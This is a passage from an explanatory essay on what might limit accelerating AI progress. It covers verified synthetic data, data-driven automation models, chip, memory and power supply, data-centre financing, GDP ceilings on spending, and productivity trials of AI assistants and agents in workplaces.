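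The ordinary pages in this comparison were unfiltered, so a company that already filters its data would probably gain less. Kang and colleagues also tested only one round. Still, rewriting seems to get more training value out of existing pages by making their facts easier to learn, though it can't add facts that no page contains.

### What an outside check adds

A model can go beyond its training text if something outside the model sorts its good output from its bad. Asking the model to sort its own output works poorly. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, models that revise their own text usually stop improving within a few rounds, and faulty reflection can reinforce a mistake.

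Some ways of checking an AI model's work don't depend on the model's own judgment. A test suite runs a program and checks whether it does what it should. A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. In AI research, an engineer can test a proposed change by training a small model with it and measuring the result.

One round of training on checked output goes roughly like this, with invented numbers:

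1. The developer collects 1,000 programming problems with tests, along with some solutions by people.
2. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If one attempt in ten works, it has an 81% chance of solving a given problem at least once.
3. The tests reject about 14,400 of the 16,000 attempts and keep 1,600, which cover some 810 problems.
4. The developer trains the next model on the human solutions and all the checked ones so far.
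5. The new model goes back to the problems that the old one failed.

Before the round, the model could write a correct solution but couldn't tell it from its nine failed attempts. Training on the solutions that were kept makes the model more likely to write a correct one on its first attempt. It also helps the model solve harder problems. If its success rate on a hard problem rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, its chance of producing at least one correct solution in 16 attempts goes from under 2% to 28%, and any correct solution becomes new training data.

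*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method with the same structure. It targets new examples at the current model's weaknesses, and it trains every new model from the same starting point instead of from its predecessor, so only the checked data carry over. A "strong verified labeler" supplies the answers. If that labeller is a more capable AI model, the model being trained can match it but will struggle to surpass it, a limit that a test suite doesn't impose.

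*SynthSentry* (2026) cites research in which checking AI-made data restored the usual gains from adding more data, and in which even wrong answers helped once they were labelled as wrong. It also cites evidence that this kind of self-improvement can reach a limit or reverse. If a model never produces a correct attempt, checking leaves no correct answers to train on.

### Where the checks fail

Checks make mistakes, and the mistakes matter most on hard problems. Suppose a check accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. If the model is right with probability p, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

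p / (p + f × (1 − p))

| Model's success rate, p | Correct share if f is 5% | Correct share if f is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 69% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 91% |

A check that passes one wrong answer in twenty works well for problems the model already solves half the time. On problems it almost never solves, where new training data would be most valuable, five-sixths of the accepted answers would be wrong. Training on them would teach the model to produce wrong answers that pass the check.

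Mathematics and programming have fast, reliable checks. Chan and colleagues think AI research has them too, since an agent can make a change, run it and see the result. But a measured result can still be misleading, as lucky timings were in METR's speedrun test.

In biology, checking an answer may require a laboratory experiment that takes weeks, costs thousands of dollars and gives a noisy result. A company's strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and the outcome depends heavily on luck. That leaves expert opinion as the available check, which is expensive and sometimes wrong. AI could instead learn from human demonstrations, but Chan and colleagues doubt that people could provide useful ones for AI that outperforms them. Uneven access to checks is one reason AI might improve much faster at narrow tasks than at broad ones.

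### How much of past progress came from data?

Better data has probably mattered more than the attention it gets would suggest. Patel and Han compared 2019 with 2025 and found that better data improved training efficiency 12-fold, while better model design improved it 3.7-fold. They trained small models on combinations of each year's design and text, using at most 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The two gains were mostly independent, so an old design benefited from new data about as much as a new design did.

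The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, developers were starting from the whole web and training a classifier, a small AI model, to predict which pages would improve a language model. AI was already improving the training data for language models by selecting existing text.

The 3.7-fold figure for model design excludes the gain from switching to the transformer, because developers were already using it in 2019. Gundlach and colleagues found that this gain was major.

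The 12-fold figure may not apply to the largest models. Patel and Han's biggest runs used a millionth of the compute of a run of 10^25 operations. A small model can learn only a limited amount, while a large one has room for a lot of mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a large model would have to train on it dozens of times. Better designs saved compute and also made very large training runs possible.

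Some of the gain may also come from data that resemble the test. An earlier essay, *most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that a model the size of GPT-4 would do much worse if trained on a larger version of GPT-3's data. It adds that "high quality" data in practice means data that match the tasks developers care about or, more cynically, the benchmarks.

The finding has two opposite implications for the research loop. Ryan Greenblatt points out that automated researchers could do much of this work, since they can train models on different mixtures of text and compare the scores. Because the scores show which mixtures work better, AI might speed up this research considerably if it has enough compute for the experiments. But a filter can only choose from text that exists. If synthetic data can't add to the supply of text, Patel and Han expect the main source of pretraining progress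 to stall. They did not test synthetic data, and say they have no particular reason to think it fails.

Past estimates of the return to research may include gains that came from a growing supply of text. If so, they are too high for a future in which that supply is fixed, just as they are too high for one in which the supply of chips is fixed. The overestimate would be smaller if new methods let models learn more from each token. Cunningham and colleagues cite work suggesting that most algorithmic progress has come from such methods, which would make a data shortage less of an obstacle.

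### Learning from work

Companies can also buy data. A lawyer who spends two hours writing a model answer gives the developer one example. If the lawyer spends that time writing a problem and a reliable way to mark the answers, the model can attempt the problem thousands of times. Paying experts to write problems and marking schemes therefore yields more training data than paying them to write answers, at least in fields where a good marking scheme is possible. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues wrote that laboratories spent far less on data than on compute, and predicted that this would reverse if data became the bottleneck. A company's accounts could therefore show a data shortage before its models' performance does.

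Records of people's everyday work are another source of training data. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI expects AI to train on recordings of how professionals in all fields do their jobs. Developers are also building simulated workplaces where a model can practise an office job using an email inbox, a chat account and a web browser.

These records are valuable more for their content than for their volume. If a million office workers each wrote 5,000 words a day for 250 days, they would produce about 1.6 trillion tokens a year, or half a percent of the public stock. But their records can include abandoned drafts, questions to colleagues and customer complaints, which rarely appear in finished documents on the web and could teach a model how to do the job.

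Cunningham and colleagues add this source of data to the investment loop. Better AI raises output, which generates or pays for more data, which improves AI. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the loops had a combined strength of 1.1. If 1% more data raised capability by 0.2%, and data grew in proportion to revenue, the combined strength would rise to 1.3. The second condition is hard to meet because the ten-thousandth record of the same routine task adds little.

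Farboodi and colleagues model an economy in which doing a task creates data about it, and the data make AI better at the task until it costs less than a worker. Workers therefore train the AI that replaces them. In the model, AI eventually takes over every task if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is no greater than 1/η, where η measures how strongly data raise AI's productivity.

If η is 0.5 and AI has 100 times as much data on bookkeeping as on plumbing, it is 10 times as productive at bookkeeping as at plumbing. In this kind of model, once AI does both tasks, the economy produces 10^σ times as much bookkeeping as plumbing.

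- If σ is 0.5, the economy produces 3.2 times as much bookkeeping and gets 3.2 times as much new data from it. That is little compared with a stock 100 times as large, so plumbing catches up.
- If σ is 3, bookkeeping yields 1,000 times as much new data. Its lead grows, and people may keep the plumbing.

With diminishing returns to data, η is below 1 and 1/η is above 1. Any σ below 1, the usual assumption in the weak-links argument, therefore eventually leads to full automation. That may take a long time, because with a fixed amount of capital, the share of tasks left to people shrinks ever more slowly. If the share fell to a half after 4 years, for example, it might take until year 16 to reach a quarter and year 64 to reach an eighth. In Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates, by contrast, the share halves at a steady pace.

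Data from one task can also help with another, as experience with contracts might help with insurance claims. Such spillovers can spread automation through the whole economy, but a few closely related, data-rich industries may automate long before the rest. Firms lengthen the delay because they ignore the value of their data to others. When tasks are complements, Farboodi and colleagues find that a planner would at first move more capital into the tasks with the least data.

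Once the economy can also invest in more capital, growth in the model becomes explosive, while wages rise at first and then stagnate. This result is theoretical, with no estimate of when it might happen. It assumes that data never lose their value, which is doubtful for records of last year's tax rules or software.

In the model, work by machines is a source of data in the same way as work by people. Research on model collapse suggests that this overstates how useful machine work is as training data. A log of a million invoices that an AI agent processed would be of little use for training its successor unless it also recorded which ones the agent got wrong.

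## Can chips, electricity and finance keep up?

Better data and algorithms help a company only if it has the chips to use them. In the investment loop, the company has to pay for those chips with its revenue, and other companies have to make them, house them and supply them with electricity.

Analysts measure the world's AI compute in *H100 equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a total of more than 15 million in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months.

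The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *AI chips*, is lower. The compute in the chips that companies sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. This estimate covers only new sales, while the 3.3-fold figure covers all the chips in the world, but if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at the same rate. Growth may be slowing further, though the evidence isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

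Over five years, compute grows about 100-fold at the newer rate and nearly 400-fold at the older one.

A leading AI company's compute can grow faster than the world's supply for a while if the company takes a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, roughly a ninth of the January total. If a company with that share quadrupled its compute every year while the world's supply grew 2.5-fold, it would need every AI chip in the world in less than five years.

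### Processors, memory and packaging

The supply of compute starts in chip factories, which can increase it by making more chips or more powerful ones. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, 65% more than in the previous quarter. The total compute shipped doubled, mostly because there were more chips, though the average chip was also about 20% more powerful.

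Factories can switch to AI chips quickly. Nvidia sold about 57,000 H100s and closely related chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about 550,000 a year later, according to Epoch AI's sales data. A tenfold rise is easier when AI chips are a small part of advanced chip production, because factories can reassign capacity from phone or laptop chips. As AI chips take up more of that capacity, further growth depends on new factories, which take years to build and equip. In November 2026, Epoch AI still described demand as exceeding supply.

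Memory is a second constraint. To produce each token, a chip has to read billions of a model's numbers from memory, so a fast processor with slow memory is idle much of the time. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed right next to the processor. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by US Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), describes this memory as becoming a binding constraint as models grow. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, dominate production of high-bandwidth memory and make about 70% of the world's DRAM, the broader category it belongs to.

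Prices point to a shortage of memory chips. The cost of a unit of computing power has fallen steeply in recent years, but *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that memory-chip prices have climbed.

Memory has improved too, though. Epoch AI's index of how much work AI agents can do on the world's chips accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as raw arithmetic. It rose 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power alone rose 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

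The last step, packaging, bonds a processor and its memory stacks to a shared base so that data can move between them quickly. In the short run, extra capacity in one of the three steps can barely make up for a shortage in another. If the industry can make 10 million processors, make memory for 8 million and package 9 million, it can finish only 8 million chips, and another processor factory would not raise that number.

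### Data centres and power connections

Finished chips need a building with enough electricity and cooling. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which tracks them with satellite images and permits. The record for computing capacity at a single site rose from the equivalent of 80,000 H100 chips in August 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025, and has doubled every seven months on average.

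Power plants and high-voltage lines usually take longer than that to plan and build, so a site with a large grid connection is much more valuable than an empty field. A company can get around the wait by working with developers that already control power, permits and equipment. Anthropic is doing this for its own US data centres, with several developers building at the same time. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) lists five sites with a total capacity of 1.43 gigawatts, the smallest of them 0.17 gigawatts. Three of the developers, TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, started out mining bitcoin, which also requires large power connections.

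AI companies can afford to pay a lot for early access to power because idle equipment is expensive. The data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost $35 billion. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of a data centre's cost, according to a Brookings Institution study summarised in Slashdot's *Just How Big is the AI Buildout* (2026). That would be about $23 billion at New Carlisle, so if the equipment lasts five years, leaving it idle for one year wastes about $4.7 billion.

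Delays in getting electricity limit the growth of AI more than the price of electricity does. Running the site at full power for a year would cost about $770 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner could pay double that price for all five years, an extra $3.9 billion, and still come out ahead if doing so got the site running a year sooner. This is why a company might install expensive generators instead of waiting for the grid.

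### How much electricity would AI need?

The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months, and its computing capacity every seven months. Power has therefore grown 2.3-fold a year and compute 3.3-fold, so compute per watt has grown about 1.4-fold a year.

Comparing individual chips gives a similar figure. In Epoch AI's data, the H100 provides about 1.8 times as much compute per watt as the A100, which Nvidia released a little over two years earlier. That is an improvement of about 30% a year.

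The chips in the January 2026 total needed more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses. If efficiency keeps improving at the rate of the largest sites, their power needs would grow like this:

| Growth in compute a year | Growth in power a year | January 2028 | January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.8-fold | 31 gigawatts | 97 gigawatts |
| 3.3-fold | 2.3-fold | 53 gigawatts | 280 gigawatts |
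| 2.5-fold, with no gain in efficiency | 2.5-fold | 63 gigawatts | 400 gigawatts |

For comparison, the United States uses a little under 500 gigawatts on average. The table's starting figure covers only the chips and leaves out the power needed for cooling and other equipment. In July 2026, Epoch AI put AI's total power draw at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's. If the true starting point was 20 gigawatts, every figure in the table would double.

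The consulting firm McKinsey projects that demand for data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, according to The Information. The slower path in the table would pass that level towards the end of 2030, and the faster one in 2029. The projection therefore roughly fits the current growth of chip sales, but not a return to the earlier, faster pace.

Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have announced a financing programme intended to support more than 20 gigawatts for leading AI companies by the end of 2028. Its first deal covers just over one gigawatt. On the slower path, AI would need about 45 additional gigawatts from 2026 to 2028, so the full programme could cover a little under half.

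### Local opposition

A data centre project can have chips, power and money and still fail because local residents oppose it, often over noise, water use and the prospect of higher electricity bills. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Projects cancelled over the last three years were worth $85 billion.

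Opposition has slowed the build-out only slightly so far. Three years of US cancellations total $85 billion, which would pay for about 2.7 gigawatts at New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt. Epoch AI puts worldwide investment in AI at close to $1 trillion a year, so the cancellations add up to less than a tenth of one year's spending.

That comparison leaves out projects that opposition delayed or that developers never proposed. It also counts a project as lost even if the developer later built it in another county. Opposition would matter much more if it spread to places with spare grid capacity, because developers can't easily replace those sites. Cunningham and colleagues think political and social barriers could stop a technically possible acceleration.

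### What AI does for its own hardware

AI can ease these shortages by getting more work out of existing equipment or improving the next generation of it. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve agent had found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide compute. That is equivalent to a lot of chips at Google's scale, but a compute supply that grows 2.5-fold a year grows by 0.7% in about three days.

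OpenAI's savings were larger. Its GPT‑5.6 model helped cut serving costs by 20%, equivalent to about three months of growth in the chip supply. For efficiency gains to keep substituting for new chips, AI would have to deliver another 20% cut every three months.

Some energy savings run out quickly. In 2016, DeepMind reported that machine learning had cut the energy Google used for cooling a data centre by up to 40%. If cooling takes a tenth of a site's electricity, a 40% cut frees 4% of the site's power, and eliminating cooling altogether would free only 10%.

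Better chip design has more potential, because it helps at several points in the supply chain. A chip that does twice as much work with the same power and memory halves the number of packages, buildings and grid connections needed for a given amount of work. AlphaEvolve's circuit design for Google's chips shows that AI can contribute to this, but one circuit is a small part of a chip. AI also can't do much yet to shorten the years it takes to build a factory, and a new design doesn't reach customers until a factory makes it.

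### How a shortage weakens the investment loop

A shortage changes how much compute a dollar of revenue buys. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the research loop had 0.6 of the strength it needed for acceleration, and spending revenue on training chips added 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues include another term for revenue spent on chips used to run experiments and AI researchers. If 1% more of those chips sped up algorithmic progress by 0.2%, this term would add 0.2, for a total of 1.3.

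That total assumes that 1% more spending buys 1% more compute. When factories are already running at full capacity, some of the extra money only pushes up prices. If 1% more spending bought just 0.5% more compute, the two spending terms would fall by half:

0.6 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.95

The total is now below 1, so progress no longer accelerates by itself. *GATE* models the same problem with adjustment costs, which make it expensive to add chips quickly. These costs would fall once new factories opened, so a shortage might only delay an acceleration.

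### Where the money comes from

The investment loop has run fastest at Anthropic. The company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. By May 2026, its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, about five times the roughly $9 billion it had reached when 2025 ended. Revenue had therefore overtaken compute spending, which was at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter, but revenue also had to cover wages and other costs.

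If compute spending quadruples again, it will reach about $160 billion a year by the autumn of 2027. Revenue would have to grow to 3.4 times its May level to match it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that revenue at AI companies typically grows about threefold a year, with Anthropic an exception.

They also note that outside investors, rather than customers, finance most of these companies' spending. The loop therefore depends largely on investors' expectations. When a model improves, investors expect higher future revenue and pay for chips now. This makes the loop faster, because the company doesn't have to earn the money first, but a loss of investor confidence can interrupt it.

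Even a company with plenty of money has to guess how much compute it will need. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) explains that AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. In April 2026, Anthropic had too little compute, and paying customers ran into usage limits and outages.

A company can just as easily buy too many chips. Suppose it orders 18 months ahead and expects demand to grow fourfold a year, but demand grows only threefold a year. The company has bought enough chips for 8 times its starting demand, but demand has reached only 5.2 times that level. Despite the rapid growth, it has about 54% more capacity than it needs.

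The largest technology companies have usually paid for data centres out of their own profits. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. These figures may understate the build-out because such companies increasingly lease data centres instead of buying them, as Soto and colleagues point out.

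When a company's spending exceeds its cash from operations, it has to borrow, draw on savings, sell shares or return less money to shareholders. Mark Zandi, an economist at Moody's, has warned that AI revenue can't keep paying for both infrastructure and shareholder returns. He also compares the situation to the internet boom, when investors were right about the technology's economic potential but many still lost money (Pringle, 2026, *AI investors face a 'looming math problem,' warns top economist*).

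### Borrowing against future revenue

Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for US data centres in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the build-out. The larger part works like this:

1. Investors commit $34.5 billion to a company that exists only for this deal.
2. That company buys more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
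3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. It then covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

The other part is $15.2 billion for the five data centres, and Google would cover some of the losses if Anthropic's partner Fluidstack stopped paying rent. Together, the debt for the chips and buildings comes to about $45 billion per gigawatt. This is close to the estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity costs up to $50 billion.

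The interest rates reflect how risky lenders thought the deal was. The largest group of lenders, which had Broadcom's protection, accepted 5.75%. Lenders without that protection, who also get repaid last, asked for 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on compute growth.

The deal is good evidence that companies like Anthropic can borrow far more than they earn, but weaker evidence that lenders trust their revenue. Only $4.5 billion (13%) of the chip debt has no guarantee from Broadcom. Broadcom's business also depends on AI, so if demand for AI fell sharply, Broadcom would sell fewer chips at the same time as it had to pay for Anthropic's.

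Shares in AI-related companies fell soon afterwards. The main index of US-listed chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. A fall like this makes selling new shares less attractive and may lead lenders to ask for higher interest. If all $30 billion of the protected debt had carried 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%, it would have cost about $825 million more a year. Anthropic spends that much on compute in about eight days, so more expensive credit would not stop the build-out, though a refusal to lend at all could.

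Any effect on the supply of compute would take time to appear. Lenders pay out the chip money in about 16 stages as the machines arrive, with around $24 billion due by the summer of 2027. Investors have therefore already committed the money for many of next year's chips. A lasting loss of confidence would mainly reduce what companies can order for 2028 and later.

The economist Servaas Storm expects such a loss. *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (Storm, 2025) argues that the strategy of adding ever more data, chips and money must fail, and that the investment bubble will burst. It puts planned data centre investment between 2026 and 2030 at $5 trillion.

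If two-thirds of that money buys equipment that lasts five years, replacing the equipment costs about $670 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of about $72 billion in the first half of 2026, using the latest figure for each. That is roughly a ninth of the replacement cost, before deducting the companies' other costs. Other companies also earn money from AI chips, so the real gap is smaller.

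If revenue tripled every year, it would grow ninefold in two years. The investment could therefore pay off if recent growth lasted a little longer, but would lead to very large losses if growth stopped soon. Anthropic's revenue grew fivefold in the five months after Storm's paper, which suggests that customers will pay, but doesn't show that they will pay enough to justify $5 trillion.

### Running out of GDP

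Even if investors stay confident, they can't spend more than the economy produces. Juniewicz (2026) estimates in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* that investment in AI data centres, chips and networking equipment came to about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. For computers, the estimate counts only spending above its earlier trend.

How fast this share has to rise depends on chip prices. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, so a dollar buys about a third more compute each year. For the compute in new chips to grow 2.5-fold a year, spending then has to nearly double each year (2.5/1.32 ≈ 1.9).

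If GDP stayed constant, AI spending that doubled every year would rise from 0.8% of GDP to 26% in five years and 51% in six. All US investment, including homes, factories and roads, is about a fifth of GDP. AI spending would reach that level in less than five years.

Basil Halperin, one of the economists behind the network model of software, chips and output, calls this problem "running out of GDP". Cunningham and colleagues cite a forthcoming paper by Halperin for the argument that productivity may not grow fast enough to support continued investment in AI research.

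If AI makes the economy grow faster, the limit on spending will rise too. The table shows how long spending would take to rise from 0.8% to 30% of GDP at different growth rates.

| GDP growth a year | Time if spending doubles every year | Time if spending grows by 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.4 years | 15 years |
| 5% | 5.6 years | 17 years |
| 15% | 6.5 years | 30 years |
| 30% | 8.4 years | never |

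As long as spending doubles every year, faster economic growth barely delays the ceiling. Growth of 4% to 5%, which Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline, would delay it by about three months, and growth of 15%, the top of Amodei's range, by little more than a year. The reply is much stronger if spending grows more slowly, because GDP could then keep up.

The ceiling would slow the growth of compute but not stop it. If AI's share of GDP stopped rising and the economy grew by 2% a year, AI spending would also grow by 2%, and cheaper chips would increase the compute bought per dollar by about a third a year. Compute sales would then grow by 35% a year and double every 2.3 years, compared with every nine months now. If the economy grew by 15% a year, they would double every 20 months.

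At least one detailed forecast already implies a slowdown of this kind. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) describes the central case in a Brookings paper by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School. In that case, US spending on AI infrastructure, including power systems, totals $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. It averages 3.63% of GDP, a larger share than in two earlier American infrastructure booms. If spending started at 0.4% of GDP in 2025 and doubled every year, it would instead average about 13% over the same period.

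AI's help with chip design would matter more once spending on compute stopped rising as a share of GDP. Spending now nearly doubles each year, which accounts for most of the growth in compute. Once its share of GDP levels off, most of that growth has to come from better and cheaper chips. If AI research doubled compute per dollar every year, instead of raising it by a third, total compute would keep doubling every year without taking a larger share of GDP.

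## Are firms and workers producing more with AI, and what slows adoption?

Investors in data centres are betting that customers will gain enough from AI to cover the cost. Most of those customers are ordinary firms, whose employees use AI to answer complaints, write reports or read medical scans. The investment loop can spread beyond the AI industry only if AI helps these firms produce more.

### Trials in ordinary workplaces

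The best-known workplace study followed 5,172 customer-support workers at a large software firm. The firm gave them an AI assistant at different times, so Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond could compare workers who had it with workers who did not yet. According to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review by the economist Alex Imas, the assistant helped workers resolve 14% to 15% more problems per hour. Less experienced workers gained 30% to 35%, while highly skilled workers gained very little and the quality of their work sometimes fell slightly.

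Imas also describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary breast cancer screening, with two readings of each scan, or screening with AI support. The AI-supported screening required 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no increase in the rate of false alarms.

AI can also make work worse. In a trial with 758 management consultants, those with GPT-4 worked 25% faster on tasks that suited the model. On a task beyond its abilities, they did 19 percentage points worse than consultants without it, apparently because they trusted its confident-sounding mistakes.

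Few trials measure whole businesses. One followed 640 small business owners in Kenya for five months, some of whom were given an AI adviser through WhatsApp. On average, the adviser had no significant effect on revenue or profits. Businesses that had already been doing well did about 15% better with it, while weaker ones did 8% to 10% worse, perhaps because their owners were less able to tell good advice from bad.

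### Tests of AI agents

Most of these trials tested AI that gives advice. An agent carries out the task itself, so it could save much more labour.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 647 customer-service workers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in August 2024. About half supervised an AI agent that handled standard requests, while the rest answered every chat themselves. Chats were 3.2% shorter on average with the agent, and customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem.

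Only about 6% of chats were simple enough for the AI agent. These became 16.8% shorter, but customers rated them 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale. The other chats became 1.8% shorter and got slightly better ratings, because workers could give them more attention. These other chats account for more than half of the overall saving because there were so many of them.

A person had to take over 65% of the chats that the agent started. When a person took over only after the monitoring software had detected a frustrated customer, the chat took 41% longer than one a person handled from the beginning. Agents have improved a great deal since 2024, so people would probably have to take over less often now.

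In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent to make advertisements. In the October 2026 version of the paper, human-AI teams made 50% more ads per worker than human pairs, and their ads had better text. Since human pairs had two workers, one person with an agent made about three-quarters as many ads as two people together.

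Two studies from autumn 2026 found smaller benefits. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, a randomised trial in which people edited the design of a social media app, product managers saved time on the simpler edits, but professional designers saved time only on the most complex one. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, engineers tried agents on two separate days and completed no more tasks, and worked no faster, than they did without them. The researchers attribute much of this to inexperience with agents. By the second day, the quality of the code engineers wrote with agents was closer to that of the code they wrote on their own.

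A much longer study supports that explanation. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company for 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of accepted *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review.

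The company reached the target in the tenth month. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising with use to about 1.5 times the original level. A trial that lasts a day or two would miss most of that gain.

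The additional pull requests were larger than before, so developers did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But this company paid for unlimited AI use, and its developers chose when to start, so He and colleagues treat the result as closer to an upper bound than to what a typical firm should expect.

### How many people use AI, and how much?

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely because surveys ask different people different questions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports newer US Census Bureau figures. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) covers employees, and McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* covers companies.

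| What the survey measured | Share |
|---|---|
| US businesses that use AI (Census Bureau, reported December 2026) | 25% |
| Firms in four countries that use AI (Yotzov and colleagues) | 69% |
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year (Gallup, third quarter of 2026) | 53% |
| US employees who use it daily (Gallup) | 16% |
| Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit (McKinsey, August 2026) | 37% |

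Adoption is still growing, and the Census figure rose to 18% in December 2025. That figure weights all firms equally, whatever their size, and larger firms are more likely to use AI. Yotzov and colleagues also count robots and older kinds of machine learning as AI, which raises their figure.

AI use is widespread but often light. The executives in the survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If AI let them work twice as fast during those hours, it would save them 1.5 hours, or about 4% of a 40-hour week.

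Agents may be changing this. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of people using OpenAI's agent Codex rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and grew fastest outside its original audience of software developers. More than 10% of users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. But these users chose the product, and adoption outside OpenAI is uneven.

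### What shows up in firms' results and in pay

In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives said AI had not affected their firm's labour productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment. The average reported productivity gain was 0.29%.

That average could miss very large gains. Executives chose from five answers, and the researchers counted every gain above 5% as 7.5%, so a firm that had doubled its productivity would count the same as one that had raised it by 6%. The survey also ended before most of the growth in Codex use.

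The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7%. The productivity gain works out to just under half a percentage point a year, which is between Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points for total factor productivity (TFP) and Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.68. Executives in these surveys have predicted their own firms' sales fairly well a year ahead, but predicting the effects of a new technology is much harder.

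*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives and also found small gains. Imas reports that productivity rose by about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services in 2025 and by about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The executives expected these effects to roughly double in 2026. They perceived larger gains than their firms' revenue implied.

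In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, teachers and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, which don't depend on anyone's impression of AI, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. By December 2024, any average effect on earnings or hours was smaller than 2%.

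Output may still have risen. Pay records don't show when a worker gets more done for the same salary, and 85% of chatbot users said they put the time they saved into other tasks. But the time savings were modest, averaging 3% in the 2025 version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025). The records also end before agents were in wide use.

### From a faster task to a more productive firm

A large gain on one task can be a small gain for the firm. Here is an example with invented numbers:

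1. Writing reports takes up 20% of an employee's week, and AI cuts that time by 30%. The employee saves 6% of the week.
2. Half of the staff use AI, so the firm saves 3% of its staff time.
3. Half of the saved time goes into work that customers pay for, so output rises by about 1.5%.

An experiment on report writing would correctly find a 30% saving, and the firm's executives would correctly report that little had changed.

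More output at one stage can also be held up at the next. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured this with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier. The table shows output after adoption as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been.

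| | Autocomplete only | Autocomplete and agents |
|---|---|---|
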